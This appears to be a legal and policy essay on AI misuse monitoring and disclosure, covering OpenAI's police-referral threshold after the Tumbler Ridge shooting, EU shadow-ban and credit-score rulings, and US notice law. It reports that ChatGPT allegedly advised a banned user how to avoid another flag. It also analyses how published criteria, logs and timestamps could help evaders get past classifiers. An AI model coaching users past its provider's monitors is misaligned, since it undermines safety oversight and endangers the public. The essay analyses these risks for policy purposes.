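OpenAI used two thresholds. The first is the score above which a classifier flags a conversation, and an evader who knew that score could use it directly. The second is the test that staff then apply to decide whether to call the police. In June 2025 the classifier flagged the conversations and people read them. If OpenAI made a mistake, it was at the second stage, where secrecy about detection methods was irrelevant.

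Publishing the referral test probably deters very little, because most people who read that OpenAI reports only imminent threats will conclude, correctly, that it won't report them. A simple warning that staff may call the police is likely to deter more. OpenAI published both in an August 2025 post, after the ban and more than five months before the attack. The shooter may never have read the post, so we can't learn from this case how well such a warning works on people who read it.

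Knowing the test might have helped a user stay below it. O'Leary explained that OpenAI changed its criteria because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of planned violence. This suggests that reviewers had been looking for those three things, and someone who knew that could leave them out. In June 2025, though, the user fell short of the threshold before OpenAI had published it. People who tell a chatbot about violent thoughts are not necessarily being strategic, and a careful planner could avoid a report more simply by not mentioning the plan to ChatGPT at all. I therefore expect disclosure to increase evasion only slightly for threats of violence, and less than for exploit requests, where the offender needs the model's help.

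Al-Sibai also raised the danger of swatting, in which someone makes a false threat in another person's name so that armed police raid the victim's home. People who worry about evasion tend to miss this danger. If OpenAI published a precise threshold for reporting users to police, a swatter would know what to type to trigger a report.

The better argument for publication is that outsiders might have seen that the threshold was too high. The wording alone would not have shown them this. A version of the test was public from August 2025, and the public complaint was that OpenAI reported people at all. A reader would reasonably have assumed that "an imminent threat" covered a user whose messages had alarmed OpenAI's own staff. To learn that this was wrong, outsiders would have needed figures, or anonymised examples of cases that met the threshold and cases that didn't.

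Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a brief digest of another Wall Street Journal report, has since put OpenAI's police referrals at 15 to 30 a year. OpenAI gave its weekly users as 800 million in November 2025, so even the higher number is about one referral a year for every 27 million users. That rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many accounts OpenAI bans for violence.

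Suppose OpenAI bans 1,000 accounts a year for violent content and refers 30 of them to police, and that three of the 1,000 users would go on to attack someone. (Only the 30 is a real figure.) Referring everyone would report all three attackers, but also 997 people who were no danger, many of them perhaps writing fiction or venting. Referring 30 avoids reporting nearly all of those people but may miss all three attackers. OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress of needless police involvement. That is a reasonable way to frame the choice, but people outside the company can't judge how it balances these concerns without the real numbers.

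A yearly total of bans and referrals would help evaders very little, because they could not learn from it what to write. O'Leary promised to work on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement". OpenAI's headline totals for the first half of 2026 do not include the number of bans or the number of referrals.

Any threshold short of reporting everyone will miss somebody, so one terrible miss does not prove that the June 2025 test was unreasonable. The stronger evidence against the test is that OpenAI's own staff disagreed about the case at the time, and that the company now says it would decide differently.

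### What the ban told the user

A ban is itself an event notice. OpenAI said it banned the shooter for using its models "in furtherance of violent activities", as quoted in BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. In its April 2026 post on community safety, OpenAI wrote that most bans for violence happen between the company and the user, "making clear they have crossed a line".

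She learned from the ban that OpenAI had noticed her conversations and objected to them, but presumably not that staff had discussed calling the police. As weeks passed without police asking about the chats, she could have worked out that OpenAI had not reported her.

In September 2026 the magazine Mother Jones reported on how she used the second account. Its reporter, Mark Follman, had seen large parts of the chat history. In an interview for *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), he said that she told ChatGPT about the ban, and that the chatbot explained the reason for it and suggested how to avoid another flag. If this is right, the advice came from OpenAI's own model and not from a published policy. A provider gains little by keeping its detection methods off its help pages if its chatbot will discuss them with someone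 the provider has just banned.

It is much less clear that ChatGPT's advice was effective against OpenAI's monitors, since it may have been only a guess about how they work. Follman asked OpenAI whether its systems ever flagged the second account, and the company declined to answer. If they did, staff failed to act on a second warning, and evasion had little to do with the outcome. If they did not, she may have evaded the classifier, or the classifier may have been too weak to detect her anyway. OpenAI could settle the question by saying whether the account was flagged, which would teach evaders very little.

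As a safety measure, the ban also had the drawback of alerting the user that someone was watching without giving the police any information. OpenAI then couldn't see what she did next until the second account was discovered. Banks, by contrast, sometimes have to report a customer without telling them. Withholding the notice would not have helped here, since users can tell when their account stops working. For a user who really is dangerous, the missing step was a report to the police.

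### The published criteria since the shooting

OpenAI has now described its test for police reports several times.

| Source | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's spokeswoman in The Wall Street Journal, on the June 2025 decision | Credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others | A report, had the case met the test |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Imminent threat of serious physical harm to others | OpenAI "may" report |
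| O'Leary, February 2026 | Imminent and credible risk, even if the user does not discuss target, means and timing | OpenAI would report the June 2025 account |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others, with the same flexibility | OpenAI notifies the police |

The wording has changed surprisingly little. The earlier version said OpenAI "may" notify the police, while the April version says it does and omits "serious physical". The risk must still be imminent and credible. Yet according to OpenAI, the same conversations failed the test in June 2025 and would pass it now. The public wording evidently leaves most of the decision to the reviewers' judgement and to internal guidance. In the April post, OpenAI mentions "structured criteria" for assessing the overall level of risk but does not list them.

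OpenAI keeps the criteria flexible because people planning violence may not spell out their plans in a chat. Flexibility should also make reports harder to evade, since a user who leaves out the target can no longer count on avoiding one, though OpenAI has not presented this as a purpose. But honest users can't predict the outcome either. A crime novelist who works through a shooting scene with ChatGPT can read everything OpenAI has published and still not know what would get her reported to the police. It is also unclear how reviewers judge that violence is imminent when the user has not mentioned timing. They may rely on signs of preparation or a change in behaviour, but OpenAI has not explained this.

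OpenAI has also narrowed users' privacy in cases of self-harm. In his September 2025 post *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman wrote that the company would try to contact the parents of a user under 18 who had suicidal thoughts. If it could not reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may also get a notice if the system and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress. The notice gives them only the information they need to keep the teenager safe, and they cannot read the conversations.

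David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, told reporters that companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds" and called for one national minimum. Canada's existing privacy law does not require private companies to report troubling behaviour to the police. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, by two McGill University researchers (Owen and Hayes, 2026), urges ministers to bring chatbots under planned legislation on online harms. A threshold set by law would be public, so evaders could read it. Given how little this user seems to have needed to know, that drawback looks acceptable in exchange for a rule that applies to every provider and that courts can enforce.

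### Orders, lawsuits and the sealed chat logs

OpenAI has been less willing to hand over records of the case than to describe its rules. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in September that OpenAI had refused the province's request for the shooter's chat history. She was announcing the province's own lawsuit at the time (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

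The province's privacy commissioner, an independent regulator, is also investigating and ordered OpenAI to produce documents. OpenAI has asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026). Whatever OpenAI's grounds are, fear of helping evaders would be a weak one here, because a regulator can usually read documents without publishing them.

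The lawsuits are in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counted 30 new suits over Tumbler Ridge in early September. British Columbia's complaint alleges that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" and that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT as safe. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of the earlier claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, mental health care, firearms rules and schools. Sharma replied that OpenAI was in the United States when it decided not to report.

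A ruling on 3 December dealt directly with disclosure. OpenAI and Altman wanted the shooter's chat logs kept under seal, and US District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports three arguments from OpenAI, none of which persuaded her:

- OpenAI cited British Columbia's privacy law. Corley called the reference vague and noted that nobody in the province had asserted a privacy interest in more than a month.
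- It pointed to the continuing police investigation. Neither the police nor the province had asked for the logs to stay sealed, and the province opposed sealing.
- It relied on the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic messages. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the law applies to ChatGPT.

She added that a blanket request was especially inappropriate because the press had already published many of the conversations. She ordered the release of the documents on 8 December, with some parts withheld.

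OpenAI's reported grounds did not include the risk of helping people evade its monitoring, though it could have made that argument. The logs come from one account that OpenAI banned and another that it apparently left alone, so a patient reader could compare them to learn what its monitors miss. To succeed, OpenAI would have had to identify the risky passages and explain the risk, because Corley required specific and compelling reasons. It might also have had to reveal whether it had flagged the second account.

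The passages that remain sealed for now contain tactical advice and guidance on making explosives and other weapons. The plaintiffs, not OpenAI, asked for those redactions.

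## European law: a hidden restriction on X and a secret credit score

Judge Corley refused to seal the Tumbler Ridge chat logs because OpenAI's reasons were too general. European courts have applied a similar standard to companies that won't tell users how an automated system treated them. They rely on the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs how online services moderate what users post, and its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs what companies do with personal data. The EU adopted both laws before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the leading disputes under them concern a social media post and a phone contract.

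### How Danny Mekić found the restriction

Danny Mekić is a Dutch legal academic and privacy activist. On 11 October 2023 he posted on X, formerly Twitter, about an EU proposal to scan private chats for images of child sexual abuse. He quoted a critic of the plan and linked to a news story with the word "kinderporno" (child pornography) in its headline. X's automated detection system flagged the post.

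X then restricted his whole account. It removed his posts from search results and from the timelines of people who did not follow him, and stopped suggesting his name when someone began typing it. This is a shadow ban, a restriction on a user's visibility that the platform does not disclose to the user. Mekić, who was paying $9.68 a month for a premium account, learned of it two days later when other users told him they couldn't find him. X reviewed the post, decided that it broke no rule and lifted the restriction on 16 October, again without telling him.

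He complained to X, which later relied on three messages as its explanation:

- An automatic reply on 15 October said that a specialist would review his request and might get back to him "in select cases".
- An email dated 14 November said that X has automated mechanisms for posts that may be linked to child sexual exploitation, and that these can restrict an account. It did not say which of his posts was responsible. It added that X had safeguards to avoid catching journalists and researchers, though X itself told a court that Mekić was both.
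- A letter from X's lawyers on 12 January 2024 finally identified the post, three months after the restriction.

Mekić sued twice, without a lawyer. He brought a small claim that relied mainly on the DSA and a separate petition under the GDPR.

### The duty to give reasons

Article 17 of the DSA requires a hosting service, meaning one that stores information for its users, to give reasons when it restricts a user over illegal content or a breach of its terms. The duty covers reduced visibility, suspended payments, full or partial suspension of the service, and account closure. The service must send the user an event notice giving the restriction and its duration, the facts that led to it, whether automated tools played a part, the law or term the user allegedly broke, and how to challenge the decision.

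In the small claim, the Amsterdam District Court (2024) held that X had breached Article 17. X argued that the article covers limits on specific posts, whereas it had restricted an account. The judge answered that hiding the whole account includes hiding the posts. The judge also found all three of X's messages inadequate. The first contained no reasons, the second was far too general (and X could not prove that Mekić had received it), and the third did not explain how he could challenge the decision. X also argued that requiring notices was disproportionate given the number of posts it handles, but the judge replied that the DSA requires more transparency from the largest platforms.

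Mekić won very little under Article 17 itself. The judge refused to formally declare that X had broken the law, because by then Mekić knew why X had restricted him. He received $1.87, the price of about six days of his subscription. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, called this the first damages award under the DSA, but the judge awarded it only for breach of contract.

The contract ruling may matter more to paying users of other services. X's terms allowed it to withdraw paid features at any time, for any reason, with or without notice. The judge found these terms unfair under EU consumer law, so X could not rely on them. He accepted that fighting child abuse material justifies intervention, but X had established that this post was not such material.

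A company that explains itself only to users who sue would lose little if every case ended like this one. The judge ordered X to give Mekić an effective point of contact or pay €100 a day, up to €100,000. A regulator's fine is a larger threat, since under the DSA it can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. But according to members of parliament who later asked the government about the case, the Dutch consumer and market authority rejected Mekić's request for enforcement, partly because his civil case was already under way.

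### Trade secrets and the right to an explanation

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require a company to tell people how it uses their data, even if they don't ask. Article 15 lets anyone request a copy of their data and information about its use. Article 22 covers decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. For these decisions, Articles 13 to 15 also require the company to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the person can usually demand human review and contest the result.

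Mekić had asked X for all the information behind the restriction. A month later, X formally answered by referring him to sections of its privacy policy. On 4 July 2024, the day before the DSA ruling, the Amsterdam District Court (2024) decided that this answer was not enough.

X had argued that the decision was not automated because people had set the parameters of its detection system. The court looked instead at whether a person had taken part in the decision to restrict this account, and nobody had. A later review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer has the authority to change the result and considers all the relevant data.

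The restriction was also significant enough, because Mekić used the account for his profession and being harder to find affected his work. The court also considered how much worse the consequences could have been if X had reported him to the American organisation that collects reports of child abuse material, though it found too little evidence that X had done so.

The court therefore read Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR as requiring X to tell Mekić about the restriction when it imposed it, along with the next steps and possible consequences. This reading is demanding, because companies usually try to satisfy those articles with a general privacy policy. It brings the GDPR's requirements close to the individual notice that Article 17 of the DSA requires.

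At the hearing X said that a full answer would reveal trade secrets, which it feared Mekić would publish. The court found that X had barely supported this claim and had not connected it to particular data. The court ruled that Mekić had no right to the algorithm, which he had not asked for, but was entitled to know the factors the system had considered, in enough detail to understand and contest the decision. X also had to disclose any reputation scores and labels attached to his account, along with his records in Guano, an internal log of every action taken on an account. The penalty for delay was €4,000 a day.

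### The appeal and the risk of evasion

X handed over the Guano notes with large parts blacked out, and appealed. MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026) reports that Mekić had received only about 10% of his data. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the district court meanwhile upheld penalty payments against X.

At a hearing in September 2025, X argued that bad actors could compare such logs with the posts that triggered them and work out what the system looks for. Three University of Amsterdam researchers disputed this in an unpaid expert opinion for the appeal, *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen* (Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš, 2025). They argued that the log records the results of moderation, such as the type of flag and the measure taken, and not the logic behind them. In this case an evader would learn that X watches for the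 word "kinderporno", which anyone could guess.

They also thought that future requests from real offenders carried little risk. X can check the identity of people who ask for data, which should deter those who use false names, and it can refuse some requests from people who persistently break its rules. Reconstructing a modern classifier takes many trials, and the classifier may have changed by the time the logs arrive. Users can already test many restrictions by checking whether their posts appear.

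The weakest part of this argument is the point about scale. Someone who runs thousands of fake accounts can already run many trials, and logs from all those accounts would be more informative than Mekić's. Identity checks would stop some requests for those logs, but not requests from someone who recruits real account holders. The researchers had not seen the blacked-out passages and acknowledged they couldn't rule out every risk.

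On 14 April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely rejected X's objections. Its judges read the unredacted notes and considered each type of information separately. The table is based on ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026).

| Information in the notes | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Content labels, such as "not suitable for work" | Disclose | X could not explain why showing them to this user would help anyone get round its systems |
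| Advertising labels | Disclose | They showed a level of reliability, not how the system works |
| Spam filter labels | Disclose | There were few, some were out of date, and X showed no concrete risk |
| Account security data | Disclose | It added little to what Mekić already knew |
| Exact times of automated actions | Give only the day | Bot operators could learn how fast the systems respond |
| Employees' names | Withhold | They are other people's personal data, and Mekić did not want them |

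The court's treatment of the timestamps is the most useful part of the ruling for a provider that fears evasion. Nobody suspected Mekić of running bots, so the court must have considered what other people could do with the same kind of information. X succeeded here because it could explain how disclosure would help evaders, whereas it offered only a general fear about the content labels. Knowing the exact second of a response helps a bot operator tune a network, and Mekić could check whether the action was lawful without that detail.

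The approach is weak when risk builds up across many requests. Each user's labels may be harmless on their own, so a court that considers only what that user could do with them may approve a thousand disclosures that together reveal the boundary. A provider could use its own tests to show how many logs someone would need to reconstruct a rule. X does not seem to have offered such evidence.

In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*, the Dutch state secretary for justice, van Bruggen (2026), told parliament that the ruling applied Article 15 to particular facts and showed that grounds for refusal succeed only in exceptional circumstances. Van Bruggen did not regard it as a change in the law. The dispute, over a restriction that lasted five days, had by then taken two and a half years.

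### A refused phone contract and the meaning of an explanation

The Amsterdam appeal judges could look to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had decided 14 months earlier. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the judgment, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy excused it from saying more.

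An Austrian court had held in 2019 that this was inadequate, but the City of Vienna, which was in charge of enforcing the decision, found that the company had done enough. CK went back to court. The Vienna judges appointed an expert, who recommended that she receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data got the same value. He also recommended that she receive a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that the company had applied the same rule. The judges had reason to want such a check, because the score the company disclosed to her suggested very good credit.

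The CJEU held that the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" entitles a person to an explanation of how the system reached a particular result. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must allow the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can see which of their data it used and how. According to the Data Protection Hub's summary, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the company does not have to hand over the algorithm, and a complex formula alone would not satisfy the duty.

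Suppose, for example, that the score is 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.2c, where a stands for payment history, b for address and c for age. CK cannot tell from the formula alone whether the company has recorded an old address or what value it gives to her street. If the company told her that she failed mainly because of her address, and which address it had used, she could spot an old one without seeing the coefficients.

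The CJEU suggested that it may be enough to tell a person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is fairly safe in credit scoring, since few people would change their address just to get a phone contract. It could be dangerous for a misuse classifier, because telling someone that his request for a nerve agent recipe would have passed without the word "precursor" shows him how to rephrase it. The judgment does not require this kind of explanation, so a provider could name the messages and the rule at issue without saying what would have passed.

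The CJEU ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* discusses this procedure for companies. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that this rule was incompatible with the GDPR because lawmakers cannot decide the outcome of every case in advance.

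Private review by a judge only partly solves the problem that the user cannot argue about information she has not seen. She still can't answer the company's account of the risk, and few judges can tell whether a list of labels would help an evader. They depend on the company's experts unless they appoint their own, as the Vienna judges did.

An earlier case closed a loophole that could have let companies avoid the duty altogether. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to AI monitoring when a reviewer approves nearly everything a classifier flags, because the classifier's score would in practice decide the outcome despite the human review.

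### Exceptions for people who manipulate a service

EU lawmakers did consider that disclosure could help people cheat, and they dealt with it differently in each law.

The Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 requires online marketplaces and search engines to describe the main factors that determine their rankings. Under Article 5(6), they do not have to reveal algorithms, or any information that "with reasonable certainty, would result in the enabling of deception of consumers" or harm to consumers through manipulated search results. This exception lets companies withhold a type of information from everyone, but a mere possibility of manipulation is not enough to justify withholding it.

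Article 17 of the DSA does not require platforms to give a statement of reasons for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which roughly means spam. Notices would help spammers probe the filter, and few spammers have a legitimate interest in appealing. Irion and colleagues point out that this exception is much narrower than the secrecy X wanted.

The exception is narrowly worded but may cover many cases. Irion and colleagues added up X's figures for the Netherlands from October 2024 to March 2025 and found 4,532,028 actions for breaches of X's own rules. Of these, 4,415,694, or 97%, were automated actions against platform manipulation and spam. X would not have to give reasons for any of these that involved commercial spam. It would still have to give reasons for acting against a network of political bots, because such a network manipulates the platform without selling anything.

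The GDPR has no exception specifically for manipulators. Under Article 15(4), giving someone a copy of their data must not harm the rights of others, which can include trade secrets. Article 23 lets the EU or a member state limit the duties by law for purposes such as protecting those rights or preventing crime, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. Such a law should normally provide for telling people about the restriction, unless that would defeat its purpose. A company cannot invoke Article 23 on its own authority, and Mekić's case shows that it may have to justify each item it withholds.

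### Which duties reach AI chatbots

| Provision | What a provider must tell | Does it reach a chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| DSA Article 14 | In its terms: what it restricts, and the tools it uses, including algorithms and human review | Yes, if the chatbot is an intermediary service |
| DSA Article 15 | In a yearly report: its moderation actions, and indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools | The same, with an exemption for small companies |
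| DSA Article 17 | To the affected user: the reasons for a restriction | Yes, if it is a hosting service |
| GDPR Articles 13 to 15 | How it uses personal data and, on request, a copy | Yes |
| GDPR Article 22, with Articles 13 to 15 | The logic of significant decisions made solely by automated means | Yes, if no person really takes part in the decision |

The GDPR clearly applies, because a user's conversations, flags and account records are personal data. The DSA is harder to apply. It covers intermediary services, which transmit or store information that users supply. A chatbot looks like a hosting service when it stores prompts, files and past conversations, but not when it writes answers. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish transparency reports under the DSA, so neither treats its services as wholly outside it, though this doesn't commit them to treating every private chat as hosted content.

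Article 15 is the only one of these provisions that requires companies to report error rates. It does not specify how to calculate them, so a company could count as errors only the decisions it reversed on appeal.

The European Commission can designate a platform or search engine as "very large" if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million such users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, and in early 2026 the Commission was still considering a designation. A designated service must assess its risks, undergo independent audits and give researchers access. Articles 14, 15 and 17 do not depend on designation, and designating the search feature would not settle whether the rest of ChatGPT is a hosting service.

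The GDPR duties may become weaker. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would let companies refuse or charge for access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data, and would make it easier to justify automated decisions connected with a contract. It would also repeal the Platform-to-Business Regulation, though some provisions would stay in force for a time. The European Parliament and the member states would have to agree before any of this could take effect. In June 2026 van Bruggen still listed revising the GDPR among her government's plans.

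The change to access requests would have helped X. X told the court that Mekić was a journalist who might want to write about its systems, and the court replied that this did not make his request abusive. Under the Commission's wording, X could have argued that journalism was his real purpose.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation, but only for decisions based on certain high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or creditworthiness. A chatbot provider's own misuse classifier is not among them.

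### A chatbot account restricted for suspected weapons research

Suppose a chemist in the Netherlands designs filters for gas masks. She pays for a chatbot and spends several weeks asking it how nerve agents break down. A classifier flags her account for suspected weapons research. From then on, the provider deliberately gives her vague answers about chemistry without telling her. Anthropic briefly planned to do something similar to AI developers with Fable 5.

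Her simplest claim is under her contract. She paid for a service and received a worse one without being told. The Amsterdam small-claims judge rejected X's reliance on terms that allowed this for any reason. A Dutch court might accept a narrower term, such as one that lets the provider limit weapons-related answers while it investigates. She would probably recover only a small part of her subscription fee.

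She would argue under Article 17 of the DSA that the provider had partially suspended its service because her messages seemed to break its terms. The provider could reply that it is not a hosting service, or that a vaguer answer is not a suspension. Whether a chatbot is a hosting service is unsettled. The second reply is weaker, because the court in Mekić's case readily treated reduced visibility as a restriction, but no ruling described here deals with degraded answers. If she is right on both points, the provider owed her reasons from the day the restriction began, since her questions do not fall under the exception for commercial spam.

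A lawful notice need not reveal much. The provider could tell the user that an automated check found messages on certain dates that may breach the rules on chemical weapons and that it has limited chemistry answers for 30 days, and explain how to challenge the decision. Article 17 requires the reasons to be "as accurate and specific as reasonably possible", which leaves room to omit the score and the threshold.

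The GDPR would entitle her to more, but she would have to ask. The provider would have to give her a copy of the flags and labels on her account. If no person took part in the decision and it seriously affected her work, the provider would also have to explain the logic behind it. The provider could ask a court to let it withhold the features that raised her score, and it would have a stronger case than X had with its content labels. It could easily explain how disclosure would cause harm, since a weapons maker could use the features to reword his questions, and the possible harm is far greater than spam.

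The law gives an actual weapons maker almost the same rights. This is odd, because a platform may silently restrict someone who sends a million fake adverts but must give reasons to a user it suspects of making nerve gas. Lawmakers were probably thinking of public posts, where a restriction is hard to hide for long and the typical mass offender is a spammer.

In the most serious cases, a public body can lawfully delay the notice, but the provider cannot do so alone. Article 18 of the DSA requires a hosting service to inform the authorities if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. If a court or authority then orders the service to act against illegal content, Article 17 no longer applies, and the authority can decide when the user hears of the order.

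The chemist's biggest difficulty would be discovering the restriction. Mekić found out because other people searched for his account and told him it was missing. Nobody else sees the chemist's chats, and she has no unrestricted answers to compare with the vague ones. But she can make an access request under Article 15 without giving a reason, even if she suspects nothing, and the provider normally has a month to answer.

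## Notices and consent in privacy policies and terms of service

No federal law in the United States entitles chatbot users to the kind of explanation that Danny Mekić won from X. American users mostly have to rely on the notice every user gets in a privacy policy or terms of service, which they accept before using the chatbot. Providers use these notices to disclose that monitoring exists and what the rules are, which is of little use to evaders. In court, a company can use a notice to defend itself against claims of deception or wiretapping, and a prosecutor can use one to argue that a user's chats were never confidential.

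### Deception by omission and the Ring cameras

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a 1983 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement, an omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and the missing fact is material, meaning it would probably affect the consumer's choice. Usually the seller has told a half-truth, which misleads because of what it leaves out.

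In 1984, the FTC decided that saying nothing at all about a subject is not ordinarily deceptive, because buyers hold too many mistaken beliefs for any seller to correct them all. The case concerned International Harvester tractors that could spray hot fuel at the driver. Silence can still be unfair, and the FTC found that International Harvester's silence was unfair.

A provider would therefore clearly be in legal trouble if it promised "only you can see your chats" while staff read the flagged ones. Disclosing human review but keeping the classifier's threshold secret would probably not cause the same trouble, since few users assume anything about the threshold or would switch chatbots over it.

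The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023) alleges that until September 2017 Ring, the Amazon-owned maker of home cameras, let every employee, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, watch any customer's videos. One employee allegedly spent months viewing thousands of recordings that belonged to at least 81 women. Ring's terms contained what the FTC called a "buried half-explanation". They mentioned, in the middle of dense legal text, a right to use recordings for product improvement, but did not say that people would be watching.

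In its complaint, the FTC charged the staff access at Ring as an unfair practice, not as deception. Unfairness requires a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The deception count is about Ring's claims that its cameras were secure. The FTC blurs this distinction in its press release by saying that Ring deceived customers when it failed to restrict access. No court ruled on either theory, because Ring settled. According to EPIC's *FTC Finds Amazon Ring Cameras Responsible for “Egregious Violations of Users’ Privacy”* (2023), the proposed order required Ring to pay $5.8 million and delete the algorithms and other data products it had derived from the videos.

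An unfairness claim would be harder to bring against a well-run safety monitor, because it has benefits to weigh against the intrusion. The complaint contrasts Ring's practice with access for "a few, well-trained employees" whose conduct the company carefully monitors. Anthropic describes its review of flagged business data in similar terms.

Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard would have been a harder case. Anthropic's launch post promised notices but did not mention this safeguard, which appeared only in the system card. A reasonable reader of the post could have concluded that every safeguard was visible, and an engineer buying the model to train other models would have cared that one was not. Anthropic could have answered that its promise covered only the three safeguards the post listed and that it had disclosed the fourth in the system card. But the FTC's view of Ring's terms suggests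 that publishing a fact somewhere is not always enough.

### Consent as a defence to wiretap claims

The federal Wiretap Act forbids intercepting a communication without the consent of at least one party. Consent is no defence if the purpose of the interception is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. California's Invasion of Privacy Act generally requires everyone involved to consent. A chatbot provider is normally a party to the conversation, so it needs the consent defence less than a company whose software listens to other people talking.

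In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned Verizon, Hulu and other companies alleged that Google had used its call-centre software to listen to their calls, transcribe them and suggest replies to the human agents, without the callers' consent. Google argued that it was only a tool of the companies, not an outsider to the calls. In February 2025 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, refused to dismiss the case. She ruled that, at that stage, it was enough to allege that Google was capable of using the calls to improve its own AI models, whether or not it did so. If Google counts as an outsider, the callers' consent becomes crucial, and a message saying "this call may be recorded" arguably does not tell them that Google is listening.

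Proper disclosure can defeat such a claim early. In *Lakes v. Ubisoft*, decided in April 2025, customers alleged that the games company's website had passed their data to Meta through a tracking pixel. Another judge in the same district dismissed the case because the customers had consented. The site had shown them a cookie banner, and when they opened accounts and made purchases, they had accepted a privacy policy that described the practice. Ubisoft did not have to show that anyone had read the policy.

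Consent extends only to the purpose that the notice describes. In a 2013 case about Gmail, Google pointed to terms that let it screen messages for objectionable content. Judge Lucy Koh held that users had, at most, consented to interception for that purpose, not to scanning that built advertising profiles. By the same reasoning, a chatbot provider that says it scans for fraud and weapons development should not count on that statement to cover anything else. But it can have a good defence if it names the practice and the purpose, and it can do so without disclosing any signals or thresholds.

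### How Anthropic's privacy policy counted against Bradley Heppner

In November 2025 FBI agents searched the Dallas home of Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, and seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude (HSF Kramer, *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged*, 2026). Heppner had created the documents after receiving a grand jury subpoena, to prepare for meetings with his lawyers. He later sent them to his lawyers, but the lawyers had not asked him to use Claude.

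In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan ruled that prosecutors could read Heppner's AI chats. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) calls this the first decision of its kind. Attorney-client privilege protects communications that are between a client and a lawyer, meant to be confidential, and made to obtain legal advice. Rakoff held that the chats failed "at least two, if not all three" of these conditions, as quoted in Steptoe's *Public AI Use Not Privileged*.

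Heppner's privilege claim failed partly because Claude is not a lawyer. It also failed on confidentiality, where Rakoff relied on the privacy policy to which Claude's users agree. The policy provided that Anthropic collects both what users type and what Claude answers, according to Paul, Weiss' *SDNY Court Considers Whether AI Generated Documents Are Subject to Privilege Protections*. Fenwick's *Federal Court Rules Communications with an AI Model About Legal Strategy* notes that the policy also allowed Anthropic to disclose data to third parties, including government authorities. Heppner also lost under the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation, because he had not acted at his lawyers' direction.

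Rakoff wrote that Claude's not being an attorney "alone disposes of Heppner's claim of privilege", so the ruling did not depend on the policy alone (quoted in Cohen & Gresser's *SDNY Rules That AI Generated Documents Are Not Privileged*, 2026). Still, the ruling shows a drawback of notice that has nothing to do with evaders. Company lawyers write privacy policies to cover everything the company might need to do. A court that treats such a policy as evidence of what users expect will judge confidentiality by its broadest clause, even if the company hardly ever uses that clause.

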